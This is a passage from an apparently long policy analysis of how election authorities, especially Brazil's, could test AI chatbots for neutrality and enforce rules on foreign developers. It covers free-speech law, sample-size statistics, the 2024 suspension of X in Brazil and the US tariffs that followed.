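The deepfake cases involved people who wanted to say something, and Hawaii's law largely exempted developers of the technology. When Grok names a candidate, it is much less clear who is speaking, because the model has no constitutional rights, the user only asked a question, and nobody at the company wrote the sentence or knew it would appear.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI models' answers, partly because people have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that held back foreign communist propaganda in the post until the addressee asked for it. Because the right belonged to the American reader, it did not matter whether the foreign sender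 had any rights. A voter who wants a chatbot's advice could make a similar claim.

Peter Salib, by contrast, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answer expresses nobody's message, because the developer builds a system that can say almost anything and does not intend to communicate any particular answer. His argument is strongest when the reply is unpredictable. It is weaker when a developer has deliberately trained the model to express certain values, or has put an instruction about a politician in the system prompt, as an xAI employee did with Musk and Trump.

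US courts have not settled whether an AI model's output is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to choose which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether this would still be true if a company left the choice to an AI system. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in a lawsuit brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

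Developers may be reluctant to claim these answers as their own speech. OpenAI and Anthropic both present their chatbots as neutral. A company that told a court a recommendation was its own political opinion would undermine that image with half the electorate. It would also struggle to use Section 230, which covers material that somebody else provided. Relying on users' rights avoids both problems, so companies will probably prefer that argument.

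### How European and Brazilian law weigh the same interests

European human rights law gives governments more room to restrict election speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that the law prescribes and a democratic society needs, and a protocol to it requires free elections. In *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may limit speech before an election in ways that would not normally be acceptable. But it ruled against Britain for prosecuting Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner who had distributed leaflets about candidates' views on abortion. British law allowed people outside the candidates' campaigns to spend only £5 on such material, which the court considered practically a total barrier to publishing it.

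In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the same court voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority gave weight to Parliament's careful study of the ban and to the other media campaigners could use. The two judgments suggest that a European country could restrict chatbots' recommendations if its parliament had examined the evidence and voters had other sources of advice. A rule that stopped chatbots from explaining where candidates stand would be more like the rule in Bowman's case.

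Brazil's constitution forbids political censorship, guarantees a right of reply and calls for laws to protect elections from the influence of economic power. Its courts have used that last provision to justify orders that would be extremely unlikely in the United States. But they have also protected political opinion during campaigns. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down parts of the Elections Law that barred radio and television stations from ridiculing candidates or broadcasting opinions for or against them.

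A company challenging the ban on chatbots' opinions could cite that judgment, since the two prohibitions have very similar wording. The TSE would then have to explain why a chatbot deserves less protection than a television commentator. It could answer that only the commentator has an opinion to express, but voters who want to see the chatbot's answers would still have their own claim to see them.

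## Whether an election authority can write and test rules for a model

An election authority with a clear mandate over chatbots would still need the skill to enforce its rules. For each rule, it would have to define the model behaviour covered, collect a sample of answers, score them, find the cause of any failure, order a repair and check the repair before polling day. A mistake at any step could lead it to punish a company that had followed the rule or miss one that had broken it.

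### Turning a principle into a test

Brazil's ban on voting advice is hard to test as written, because a tester cannot score an answer for "indirect favouring" until someone decides what counts as indirect favouring. Courts were still producing new interpretations of the AI rules in September 2026, according to *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026).

A testable version might read: "When a user asks which candidate is best and has given no political views, the chatbot must not name one candidate as the best choice in more than 2 percent of answers." Two people who read the same answer would nearly always agree on whether it named one candidate as the best choice. The rule covers much less than the Brazilian one because it has to be narrow enough to enforce.

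The 2 percent allowance makes sense because a model chooses its words partly at random. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed with Brazil's electoral court, warns that identical prompts can produce different results and that no safeguard can guarantee error-free answers. If the rule allowed no errors, every company would eventually break it. The allowance should be smaller for mistakes that could keep someone from voting, such as a wrong polling date.

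Scoring needs written instructions too. In March, ITS Rio found that Gemini named an official source without linking to it in 8 percent of its answers, and that Claude did so in 15 percent. But its May report, which compared the two rounds, listed the March figures as 8 percent for Gemini and zero for Claude. It also gave the overall share for May as 27 percent in one place and 30 percent in another. These slips do little harm in a research report, but a company facing a fine would cite them in its defence. The usual precaution is to have two people score each answer separately and to publish the answers, the instructions and how often the scorers agreed.

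### Collecting answers like the ones voters get

ITS Rio used new accounts, which made its test easier to repeat but less realistic, because many voters have used their chatbot for years and it may have stored information about them. Even a new account does not remove every influence on the answers. When the researchers asked Perplexity whom to vote for as president, it advised checking the electoral zone in Mateus Leme, a town in Minas Gerais that the question had not mentioned. Perplexity had presumably inferred a location from the internet connection.

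Language also complicates testing. DeepSeek answered one of the Portuguese questions in English. ITS Rio reasonably did not count this as a factual error, but the answer would have been useless to many Brazilian voters. An authority in India or South Africa would have to repeat its tests in many languages and find people who can score the answers.

Answers also change over time and with the wording of the question. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected responses to more than 12,000 questions from 12 models over more than 100 days. To track changes, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated its distance from a reference answer. A program can do this every day at little cost, and testers can use sudden jumps to decide which answers to check. The distance does not show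 whether an answer got better or worse, because correcting a polling date and inventing a candidate can both increase it. Demos tested the five services on a single day of the Scottish campaign, so it found serious errors but could not show whether they lasted.

If a chatbot searches the web, its answer may change when a newspaper publishes a new poll, even if the model stays the same. Testers therefore need to save the pages a chatbot cites, along with the time, the exact wording, the account settings and the name of the model if the product displays it.

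It is also hard to test the product that voters use. A researcher can send thousands of questions automatically through a developer interface (API), but most voters use the app. In its plan, OpenAI distinguishes the model from the complete system that users see, and argues that the court's order calls for an assessment of the system. The plan therefore focuses on ChatGPT and leaves the API and the products that customers build with it outside its main scope. That focus reflects how most people use the model, but testing the app is slow, and faster tests through the API don't test the same system. An authority could solve this by requiring companies to give its testers automated access to the system that voters use.

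### What a dozen answers can prove

ITS Rio's two rounds of tests were too small to establish much. It used 13 questions in March and 12 in May, and left out those about trust in the voting system when it calculated how often chatbots ranked candidates. Claude's rate was 17 percent in March, which matches 2 of 12 scored answers, and 55 percent in May, which is 6 of 11.

These figures are estimates of how Claude would treat the many similar questions voters might ask. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives an interval of about 5 to 45 percent for 2 of 12 and about 28 to 79 percent for 6 of 11. The intervals overlap between 28 and 45 percent, so the underlying rate at which Claude ranked candidates might have been the same in both months.

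Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real change, so testing the difference directly is better. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives about a 9 percent probability of a gap at least this unlikely if nothing had changed. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5 percent. The case for a change is weaker still because Claude was one of seven chatbots, and the more chatbots a tester compares, the more likely one is to jump by chance.

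A larger test could have settled the question. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed in each round is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the tester an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. For rates of 17 and 55 percent, the formula gives 21 answers per round, but about 25 would be safer because the formula is less accurate for small samples. ITS Rio would have needed roughly twice as many answers as it scored.

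Smaller changes require much larger tests. A tester would need about 390 answers per round to detect a change from 45 to 55 percent, and nearly 1,600 to detect a 5-point change.

Repeating the same few questions shows how stable a chatbot is, but a tester needs a variety of questions and wordings to learn how it behaves in general. Suppose a tester asks each of 11 questions 20 times, collecting 220 answers. If the chatbot always treats a given question the same way, the tester still has only 11 pieces of evidence. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 220 answers are worth about 21 independent ones.

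In the Meta case, refusal rates were about 25 percent for Flávio Bolsonaro and 98 percent for Lula, a gap so large that a tiny test could have detected it. At those rates, ten requests for each man would likely have produced two or three refusals for Bolsonaro and ten for Lula. A test of that size would show a statistically significant difference more than 90 percent of the time.

But this would have worked only with the right wording. If Meta's filter did miss requests that left out Bolsonaro's surname, a tester who always typed "Flávio Bolsonaro" could have sent a thousand requests and found no difference. An authority can use statistics to decide how many questions to ask, but it needs someone who knows how Brazilians talk about their politicians to write them.

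Testing seven chatbots on Brazil's presidential race and 27 races for governor, with three kinds of question and 25 answers to each, would produce 14,700 answers. If two people scored each answer, taking three minutes each, scoring would take 1,470 hours of work, or nearly four weeks for a team of ten. Another AI model could do most of the scoring if people checked a sample of its judgements, but the authority would then have to show that the model had no political bias of its own.

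### When measures of neutrality conflict

Even with a perfect sample, an authority has to choose a measure before it can judge whether a chatbot is neutral. It could measure equal refusal, which means declining the same share of requests from each side, or equal quality, which Anthropic's test of paired essays is meant to measure. Testers can also record which candidate a chatbot mentions first, as the FGV researchers did in Brazil, or check whether its statements are accurate. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures because it does badly on another.

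In a hypothetical election between Alves and Braga, each candidate's supporters send a chatbot a total of 100 requests for help with campaign posts. Thirty of the requests from Alves's side and ten from Braga's ask it to state falsely that the voting machines are rigged. A chatbot that refuses every false post and writes all the others applies the same standard to both sides, but it refuses 30 percent of the requests from Alves's supporters and 10 percent of those from Braga's. To equalise the rates, it would have to write 20 false posts for Alves's supporters or refuse 20 honest requests from Braga's.

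Suppose a voter asks what each candidate would do about crime. Alves has published a detailed plan, and Braga has published a single sentence. An accurate answer would be much longer for Alves, so it would fail a test that requires equal depth for both candidates. The chatbot could pass that test by guessing at Braga's policies or by leaving out most of Alves's plan, but either would make the answer worse.

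The order of names raises a similar problem. If Alves leads the polls, a chatbot that summarises them in the usual way will always put Alves first. Random order would be fairer in a plain list of candidates but odd in a report of who is winning.

An authority can avoid most of these conflicts by choosing a measure for each kind of request. For refusals, it can compare requests that differ only in the candidate's name, because supporters of different candidates may ask for different things. It can require accuracy for dates, rules and official lists, and random or alphabetical order when a voter asks who is standing. Policy summaries are harder to assess, and the best available test may be whether the chatbot reports each candidate's published positions correctly and states when a candidate has none, as Germany's Wahl.Chat did.

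A single neutrality score would hide these choices, which are political. If an authority judged chatbots by equal depth, it would help candidates who have published little. Judging them by completeness would instead favor candidates who can afford a large policy staff.

### From a failed test to a working repair

When a chatbot leaves out a candidate in a test, the model may never have learned about the candidate, a filter may have blocked the name, or the web search may have returned an old article. An outsider can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as whether web search is on (as Convovo did), whether the question goes through the app or the developer interface, or whether it gives the candidate's full name or only the first name. But confirming the cause requires the developer's logs and settings.

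The authority does not always need the explanation. Brazil's court sensibly let Meta choose the fix, because judges are poorly placed to redesign a filter and the company knows what else a change might break.

The cause does matter when several companies share control. In its plan, OpenAI treats integrations that display other companies' content inside ChatGPT separately, and argues that it cannot ensure they comply with the rules and is not responsible for how others use them. But it counts custom "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files, as part of its own service. If one of these GPTs recommended a candidate, an authority could reasonably address its order to OpenAI. If the recommendation came from another company's product built on OpenAI's model, the authority would first have to establish which company could fix the problem.

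After a developer repairs a fault, the authority should repeat the questions that failed and add new ones that the developer has not seen, because a company can easily patch a particular sentence without correcting the underlying fault. It should also ask ordinary questions, to make sure that the chatbot has not stopped answering them. If Meta's block on all images of candidates had worked equally on both names, it would have passed a test for favouritism alone.

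If a chatbot gives 300 suitable answers in a row, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such questions is below 1 percent. That result applies only to the version tested, and a new model can reverse it, as probably happened with Meta AI in April. An authority would need companies to announce model changes during a campaign, and would need to run a short set of questions every day in case they did not. The ten days between the court's order to Meta and the runoff were long enough to test one fault in one product thoroughly, but not to audit seven chatbots across the country.

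### What authorities have to work with

Britain's Electoral Commission has some experience of using AI but much less of testing it. At a budget hearing in March 2026, its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the Commission used AI to follow social media but not to produce anything sent to the public or parliament. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (Speaker's Committee on the Electoral Commission, 2026), records plans for a political finance system costing about £1.7 million, but neither the Commission's leaders nor the committee mentioned a team for testing AI models.

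The Commission still launched its deepfake pilot the following month without a special grant. Rangarajan told MPs that the money came from its existing budget, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A Home Office innovation unit, the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), helped it choose detection tools, and several private contractors ran the technology around the clock. ACE had experience from a UK government programme that tests such tools on problems including impersonation and fraud. The pilot covered England, Scotland and Wales but not Northern Ireland, according to the Electoral Commission.

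In *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, Ball (2026) reported the results that Rangarajan described at a panel in October. The system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said the posts had not had much effect.

These numbers show that an election authority can filter a huge amount of material down to an amount that a few people can read. They don't measure how many deepfakes the system missed. Someone could estimate that by planting known fakes among the posts or by checking a random sample of the posts it did not flag. The Commission now wants to be able to warn candidates within three hours of a deepfake's appearance, without first trying to find out who made it, because that can take months.

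Rangarajan also doubted that his organisation should do this work in the long run. "I think others could do it better," he said of large-scale social media monitoring, as long as the Commission could use the results. The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative has recommended that the Commission set up a permanent monitoring unit with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The unit would bring in people who already know how to test a model's answers systematically, a skill the deepfake pilot did not require.

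Chatbots are easier to regulate than deepfakes in one respect, because someone who tests a chatbot asks the question and so knows where the answer came from. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reported on 1 December that British ministers had rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians, saying there is no failsafe way to tell whether AI made something. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reported that the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August and that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

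Brazil has looked outside its courts for technical help. Correio da Manhã (2026) reported that proposed changes to the country's campaign rules included agreements with universities and other specialists who could help examine digital evidence. Federal prosecutors have a more direct arrangement with ITS Rio. Under a cooperation agreement published by the federal prosecution service (MPF, 2026), members of a working group receive the institute's chatbot reports and must contact the companies if they find a breach. Prosecutors can therefore use the institute's tests instead of building their own, but those tests use small samples and a strict definition of ranking.

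Even good technical evidence may not fit the fast procedure that Brazil's courts use during a campaign, because the judge does not wait for an expert to examine the evidence. Training slides from the regional electoral court in Mato Grosso, TRE-MT's *Inteligência artificial e eleições de risco*, explain that a right of reply under this procedure requires a flagrant and undisputed falsehood. The procedure suits cases in which a judge can see the problem. In TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), for example, the court upheld an urgent order to remove a video, posted by federal deputy Lindbergh Farias, that apparently used AI without a clear label.

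A judge cannot tell from a screenshot how often a chatbot refuses to answer. If one side's expert had 25 answers showing favouritism and the company had 400 showing none, the court would have to compare the questions, the model versions and the scoring, and the fast procedure does not allow enough time for that. A practical solution would be to have specialists approve the test method months before the campaign, so that judges would only have to decide whether a chatbot had passed.

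### What developers can see, and the limits of their own tests

Developers can do most of this work faster and better than any authority. They can run thousands of questions before releasing a model, switch individual filters on and off, and read the model's instructions, which outsiders have to guess at. They can also take test questions from real conversations, subject to their privacy rules, while an authority has to invent its own. OpenAI's plan devotes about 30 of its roughly 75 pages to the governance of its AI systems, under headings that include safeguards against vote recommendations and attempts to get around those safeguards.

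But a developer that tests its own chatbot chooses the questions, the scorer, the passing mark and which results to publish. It has reasons to avoid a test it might fail, and it can train a model on questions so similar to the test that a high score means little. In the public version of OpenAI's plan, some passages are marked "restricted", and only the court may read the details. Some secrecy is necessary because a full description of a filter would help people evade it, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests were demanding.

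A company's own tests can miss faults even when the company is honest, because people who design a filter tend to test the cases they designed it for. Meta had a legal duty to test its safeguards, complete access to its own filter and far more engineers than Brazil's electoral court. Users still noticed the difference in how the filter treated "Lula" and "Flávio" before Meta had fixed it.

The Brennan Center's tests show that outsiders can detect failures in a model's safeguards without such access. In October, less than a month before the midterms, the center followed up on the summer study and found that major models were still producing fake election images, though it could not see why the safeguards had failed.

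An election authority can still write a test for a chatbot even if its staff cannot match the developer's. It could ask parties, local journalists and university researchers to contribute questions, and keep some of them secret until the campaign. It could then require each developer to run all the questions on the product that voters use and hand over the complete answers. To check that the developer had not given the test special treatment, the authority could ask the chatbot a random selection of the same questions from ordinary accounts and compare the answers.

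## Whether national rules can reach companies and models abroad

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI belong to American companies, and DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese one. Nearly every election authority that wants to regulate chatbots therefore has to make foreign companies obey its rules.

### From a court order to a blocked service

An authority first needs an address where it can have legal orders delivered to the company. If the company has a subsidiary or legal representative in the country, a court can deliver its order there and the deadline starts to run. Otherwise the order has to go through diplomatic or treaty channels, which can take longer than a campaign.

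The order must also be specific enough to follow. Meta's *Questões Práticas de Contencioso Eleitoral Digital*, a guide for lawyers in Brazil's 2026 elections, explains that an order to remove something from Facebook, Instagram or Threads is void unless it gives the exact web address. Judges must normally allow at least 24 hours to comply, and if they suspend a whole account they must state for how long. These requirements suit posts, but a chatbot's private answer has no public address, so a complainant has to seek an order about how the chatbot behaves in general, as Lula's coalition did with Meta AI.

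If the company ignores a court order, the court can fine it daily. This works only if the court can collect the money, and courts abroad, including American ones, generally refuse to collect another country's fines. The judge therefore looks for assets inside the country, such as bank accounts or payments due from local advertisers. The court can also threaten the company's local representative or order app stores to remove the app. As a last resort, it can order internet providers to block the service.

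A company with no staff or money in the country can ignore everything before the block.

### How Brazil made X comply

Brazil's Supreme Court, not its electoral court, used almost all of these measures against Elon Musk's social network X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had issued sealed orders against seven accounts in a case about intimidation that had escalated to offline threats. X refused to comply. Tech Policy Press' *X vs. Brazil* reports that the fines rose to $26,000 a day, that the court tried to seize X's assets in Brazil, and that Moraes fined X's legal representative and ordered the representative's arrest.

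X responded by closing its Brazilian office in mid-August, which left the court with nobody to serve with its orders. On 28 August the Supreme Court rejected X's appeal, ruling that the company could not appeal on behalf of its users. Moraes then gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. He also froze the accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover the fines, reasoning that X and Starlink formed one economic group. A court might find that argument easier to make about Grok, because its developer now uses the name SpaceXSI and Starlink is part of SpaceX.

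Brazil's suspension of X began on 30 August 2024 and lasted 39 days, according to PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X*. Justice Alexandre de Moraes also threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. In September an update to the X app got around the block. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024) reports that the court told the telecoms regulator to restore the block and to suspend servers from Cloudflare and other companies that were helping the app evade it. Many unrelated websites also use Cloudflare, so a poorly targeted block could have taken them offline too.

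X complied with every demand. By the end of September it had blocked the accounts and named a representative, but it still had to prove that it had paid its fines. DW puts the original fines at 18.35 million reais. The total rose to 28.6 million, mostly because of further penalties for the days when the app update restored access. According to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024), X then sent the money to the wrong bank account, which delayed the platform's return until 8 October.

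Brazilians had voted in the first round of municipal elections two days earlier. The court won, but X was unavailable for most of the campaign. Brazil was X's sixth-largest market, with about 21.5 million users, many of whom moved to Bluesky or Threads, according to CNN (2024). Losing users to competitors probably gave X a stronger reason to settle than the fines did. The same pressure could work on a chatbot company, because voters can quickly switch to another chatbot, although businesses that have built software on its model cannot switch so easily.

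Sometimes the threat of a block is enough. In March 2022 Moraes ordered the suspension of the messaging service Telegram, which had no representative in Brazil and had ignored the electoral court's letters for months. Its founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and blamed misdirected emails. Telegram named a representative and carried out the outstanding orders, and Moraes lifted the suspension within days, before it had fully taken effect. The case went differently from X's more because Durov was less willing to fight than because the law was different.

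### Changing a chatbot for one country

A company can comply with Brazil's election rules while keeping one model for all countries, by adding a system prompt or filter that applies only to people it believes are in Brazil. It can estimate a user's location from their IP address, and may also know the account's country, the billing address or the phone number. Google used country restrictions of this kind in 2024 when it stopped Gemini from discussing elections.

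None of these signals identifies a Brazilian voter, which is what the rule is really about. Each one misses some voters and catches some people who have nothing to do with the election:

| What the filter checks | Voters it misses | Other people it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Brazilians abroad, and VPN users in Brazil | Tourists in Rio asking about elections at home |
| Language | Brazilians who write in English or Spanish | Users in Portugal, Angola and Mozambique |
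| Country of the account | Brazilians who signed up abroad or have no account | Foreigners who signed up while living in Brazil |
| Subject of the question | Voters whose wording the filter does not recognise | Anyone in the world who asks about Brazilian candidates |

Nearly 700,000 Brazilians were registered to vote from abroad in 2022. A filter based on internet addresses would give a Brazilian voter in Lisbon the version of the chatbot offered in Portugal, which could recommend a presidential candidate. A filter based on the subject of the question would solve this, but Brazil's election authority would then also be deciding what chatbots may tell residents of other countries. An American in Ohio, for example, could not get an answer about which Brazilian candidate has the best economic plan.

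A company can combine the signals, for instance by applying the rule when either the account or the internet address is Brazilian. This covers more voters but also more people who cannot vote in Brazil. Some error is tolerable, because a rule that covers 95 percent of a country's chatbot users still prevents most of the harm. The remaining gap matters most when somebody exploits it deliberately, for example if a campaign circulates a link to an unfiltered version of the chatbot.

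National rules are harder to enforce when people use a model through an app built on its developer interface. When a Brazilian newspaper's chatbot sends a question to an American model, the request comes from the newspaper's server, which may be in Virginia, so the model's developer may not know where the reader is. The newspaper does know, and a Brazilian court can easily enforce rules against it. But if a hobbyist in another country builds the app, the court can realistically pursue only the model's developer. The developer could require its customers to pass on each user's country, but it would have to trust what they sent.

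It is also unclear whether national rules can reach private messaging. The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* quotes Erick Beyruth, a researcher at the university PUC São Paulo, who warned that the Brazilian resolution gives the impression that services such as WhatsApp are immune to electoral rules. He was discussing AI-made campaign material, but a chatbot that an unknown group runs inside a messaging app would be just as hard to trace.

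### Companies without an office

Italy has tried to regulate two AI developers that had no office in the country, with opposite results. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, negotiated, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. It had a reason to comply because it wanted to do business in Europe.

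In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still open the website. Removing an app makes a chatbot harder to find and may discourage casual users, but it doesn't force the company to appear in court.

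An election authority would have even less time to act than Italy's data regulator. If a chatbot's developer ignored it, the authority could warn voters about the chatbot or ask internet providers to block it, but neither step would correct the chatbot's answers.

### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models are a separate problem because a developer may be willing to obey the rules but unable to control the copies that others run. Blocking DeepSeek's own service in Italy did not affect the copies of its R1 model that other companies were already running.

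One of those companies, Perplexity, released R1 1776 in February 2025, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Many people will consider that an improvement, but the same technique would let somebody retrain a model that refuses to recommend candidates so that it always recommends one party.

An authority can still regulate whoever offers the altered model to the public. If a Brazilian website runs it, the Brazilian ban applies to the website. If the site is anonymous and foreign, the authority can turn to the hosting company, then to internet providers. It has no practical way to stop a voter from running a model on a home computer, and little reason to try, since private use reaches nobody else.

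Campaign operatives who want to generate deceptive material at scale would benefit most from this freedom. Fernando Neisser, the electoral lawyer who doubted the court's power to create new offences, told The Rio Times that Brazil's rules burden social networks but demand almost nothing from the companies that build AI systems. Requiring developers to watermark their models' output would help with hosted products, but a skilled user could often remove the watermarking step from an open-weight model. For now, most voters use a few well-known consumer chatbots, so an authority that can enforce its rules on those can regulate most of the answers voters receive, even if it can do nothing about downloaded models.

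### What a country can threaten

Brazil has more than 155 million voters, so few consumer technology companies would readily leave the market, but they may withdraw some services there. In May 2024, Google stopped accepting political adverts in Brazil rather than meet the electoral court's new requirements for them. A chatbot company could respond similarly to a demanding rule by making its chatbot refuse all questions about elections, and voters would lose accurate answers as well as bad ones.

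The European Union has more leverage over foreign companies than any of its members has alone. Its Digital Services Act requires online services based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in a member state, who can be held liable for breaches. The AI Act has a similar requirement for developers of general-purpose models, but exempts most open-weight models. A company that wants to sell in Germany therefore needs a representative in the EU, which also helps smaller members such as Malta. The Digital Services Act also ties maximum fines to a company's worldwide turnover, so they do not depend on how much money the company keeps in one small country.

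Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act is slow. The European Commission opened its first formal investigation under the act, into X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of 120 million euros two years later. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid allegations of manipulation on TikTok. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok within two weeks of the annulment, which was fast by its standards but too late to affect that vote.

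A small country outside such a bloc has little leverage over a company beyond threatening to block its services. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media services, including Facebook, YouTube and X, because they had failed to register with the government. Protests against the ban and against corruption followed, and police killed at least 19 people on the first day. The government lifted the ban and the prime minister resigned. Few blocks end so badly, but a government may be taking a large risk when it cuts off services its citizens use every day. If an election authority in a country of 500,000 voters demanded a special version of ChatGPT, OpenAI could switch off election answers there or leave the country at almost no cost.

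### American retaliation against Brazil

Large markets are also vulnerable if the company's home government takes its side. On 15 July 2025, the Office of the United States Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to respond with tariffs to foreign practices it considers unfair (USTR, 2025). The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the investigation covered, among other subjects, "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies".

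Two weeks later the US government imposed sanctions on Moraes himself, citing arbitrary detention and violations of freedom of expression, according to the Federal Register, its official journal. Reuters' *US considers new sanctions on Brazilian judge, FT reports* (2026) describes the sanctions as punishment for overseeing the trial that convicted Jair Bolsonaro of attempting a coup. The US government removed Moraes from the sanctions list that December. The US Supreme Court struck down earlier tariffs on Brazil in February 2026, as The Financial Express' *Trump administration proposes 25pc tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* notes.

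The trade investigation continued, and on 1 June 2026 USTR (2026) announced its findings. It objected that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered American companies to take down political content and suspend the profiles of US residents, "sometimes globally". It also objected to fines, limits on companies' access to their own assets and payment systems, and the shutdown of a site. These objections cover most of the measures that Moraes had used against X. CM Trade Law's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) adds that the findings name Meta and Google as well as X.

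Public Citizen, an American consumer group, disputed in written testimony that Brazil had singled out American firms. It pointed out that Brazilian courts had issued similar orders to Telegram, to the video app Kwai and, before its sale to American investors, to TikTok. That is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it does not address the complaint about orders with worldwide effect, which would be just as objectionable if they applied to companies from every country.

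On 15 July 2026 the United States announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. It took effect on 22 July, according to *USTR Announces Final Section 301 Tariff Action on Brazil* (2026). Greer accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). The tariff also rested on five other complaints, including illegal deforestation and access to Brazil's ethanol market, so nobody can say how much of it was a response to Brazil's treatment of X. EY (2026) notes that the United States can lower the tariff if Brazil changes its practices and raise it if Brazil retaliates.

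Silva (2026) reports in *US Hits Brazil With a 12.5% Forced-Labor Tariff* a further tariff of 12.5 percent, which is unrelated to technology companies. Silva (2026) reports in *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win* that by late October, duties of 25 and 37.5 percent covered $10.8 billion of Brazilian exports.

The dispute was still growing in early December. On 25 November the United States proposed an extra 10 percent tariff on Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on some sugar, which Greer said would "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Brazil's government called the proposal unacceptable and said it was meant to force changes to the country's rules on digital commerce and on Pix, its public payment system, among other things, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs*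 (2026). The public can comment until 30 December, and a hearing will follow on 14 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026). Moraes may also face sanctions again. InfoMoney's *Governo Trump diz apoiar eleição livre no Brasil* (2026) reports that US officials discussed new ones in August, and that in October the State Department defended its measures against him in a letter to a Democratic member of Congress.

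USTR does not mention Brazil's ban on chatbots giving voting advice in its announcements. But ordering a developer to comply or face daily fines looks much like the conduct USTR condemns in them, especially if the developer has to apply the order to users outside Brazil.

So far the pressure has not visibly deterred the electoral court, which approved the chatbot ban after the sanctions on Moraes and fined Meta while the 25 percent tariff was in force. The tariffs mainly hurt exporters, who have no say in what judges decide. The effect on other countries is harder to see, because a government that drops a planned rule for fear of tariffs may never announce that it had one. The EU has faced pressure too. Weeks after it fined X in December 2025, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, and to four campaigners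 against online hate and disinformation.

### How far the companies' own rules reach

A developer can change its chatbot in every country at once without serving a legal order on anyone. This is the best practical argument for leaving the rules to companies, especially for a small country that could never make OpenAI obey. But a company's ability to reach those voters doesn't guarantee that it will serve them well.

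The most useful election features remain concentrated in the United States, followed by Brazil, which has a large market and an assertive court. Before the 2024 European elections, OpenAI directed ChatGPT users to the European Parliament's official website, so companies can provide links across many languages when a single institution publishes the information. Most countries have no comparable arrangement. The companies' rules also don't reach everywhere in practice, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in Russia, for example.

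Safeguards can also vary by language within a single product. Microsoft intended its Copilot chatbot to block questions about elections. When the European research group AI Forensics tested it in 2024, Copilot blocked about nine in ten of these questions in English but fewer than a third in German, even though German is widely spoken. The models have changed since then, and blocking questions is a crude safeguard, but the gap suggests that a company can announce one global policy and still provide quite different protection in different languages.

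Companies have less reason to fix such faults in small languages because fewer customers notice them and fewer journalists test for them. Models also have less local text to learn from. An authority in a small country knows its candidates and languages much better than a developer in San Francisco does, but it usually cannot make the developer act on that knowledge.

### What cooperation has produced

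Election authorities could gain leverage by acting together, but their cooperation has so far produced mainly guidance and contacts. In November 2023 the Association of African Election Authorities adopted principles for the use of digital and social media in elections. Before South Africa's 2024 election, the country's Electoral Commission, which had led that work, also signed an agreement with Google, Meta and TikTok to deal with disinformation. Participation was voluntary, and X did not join.

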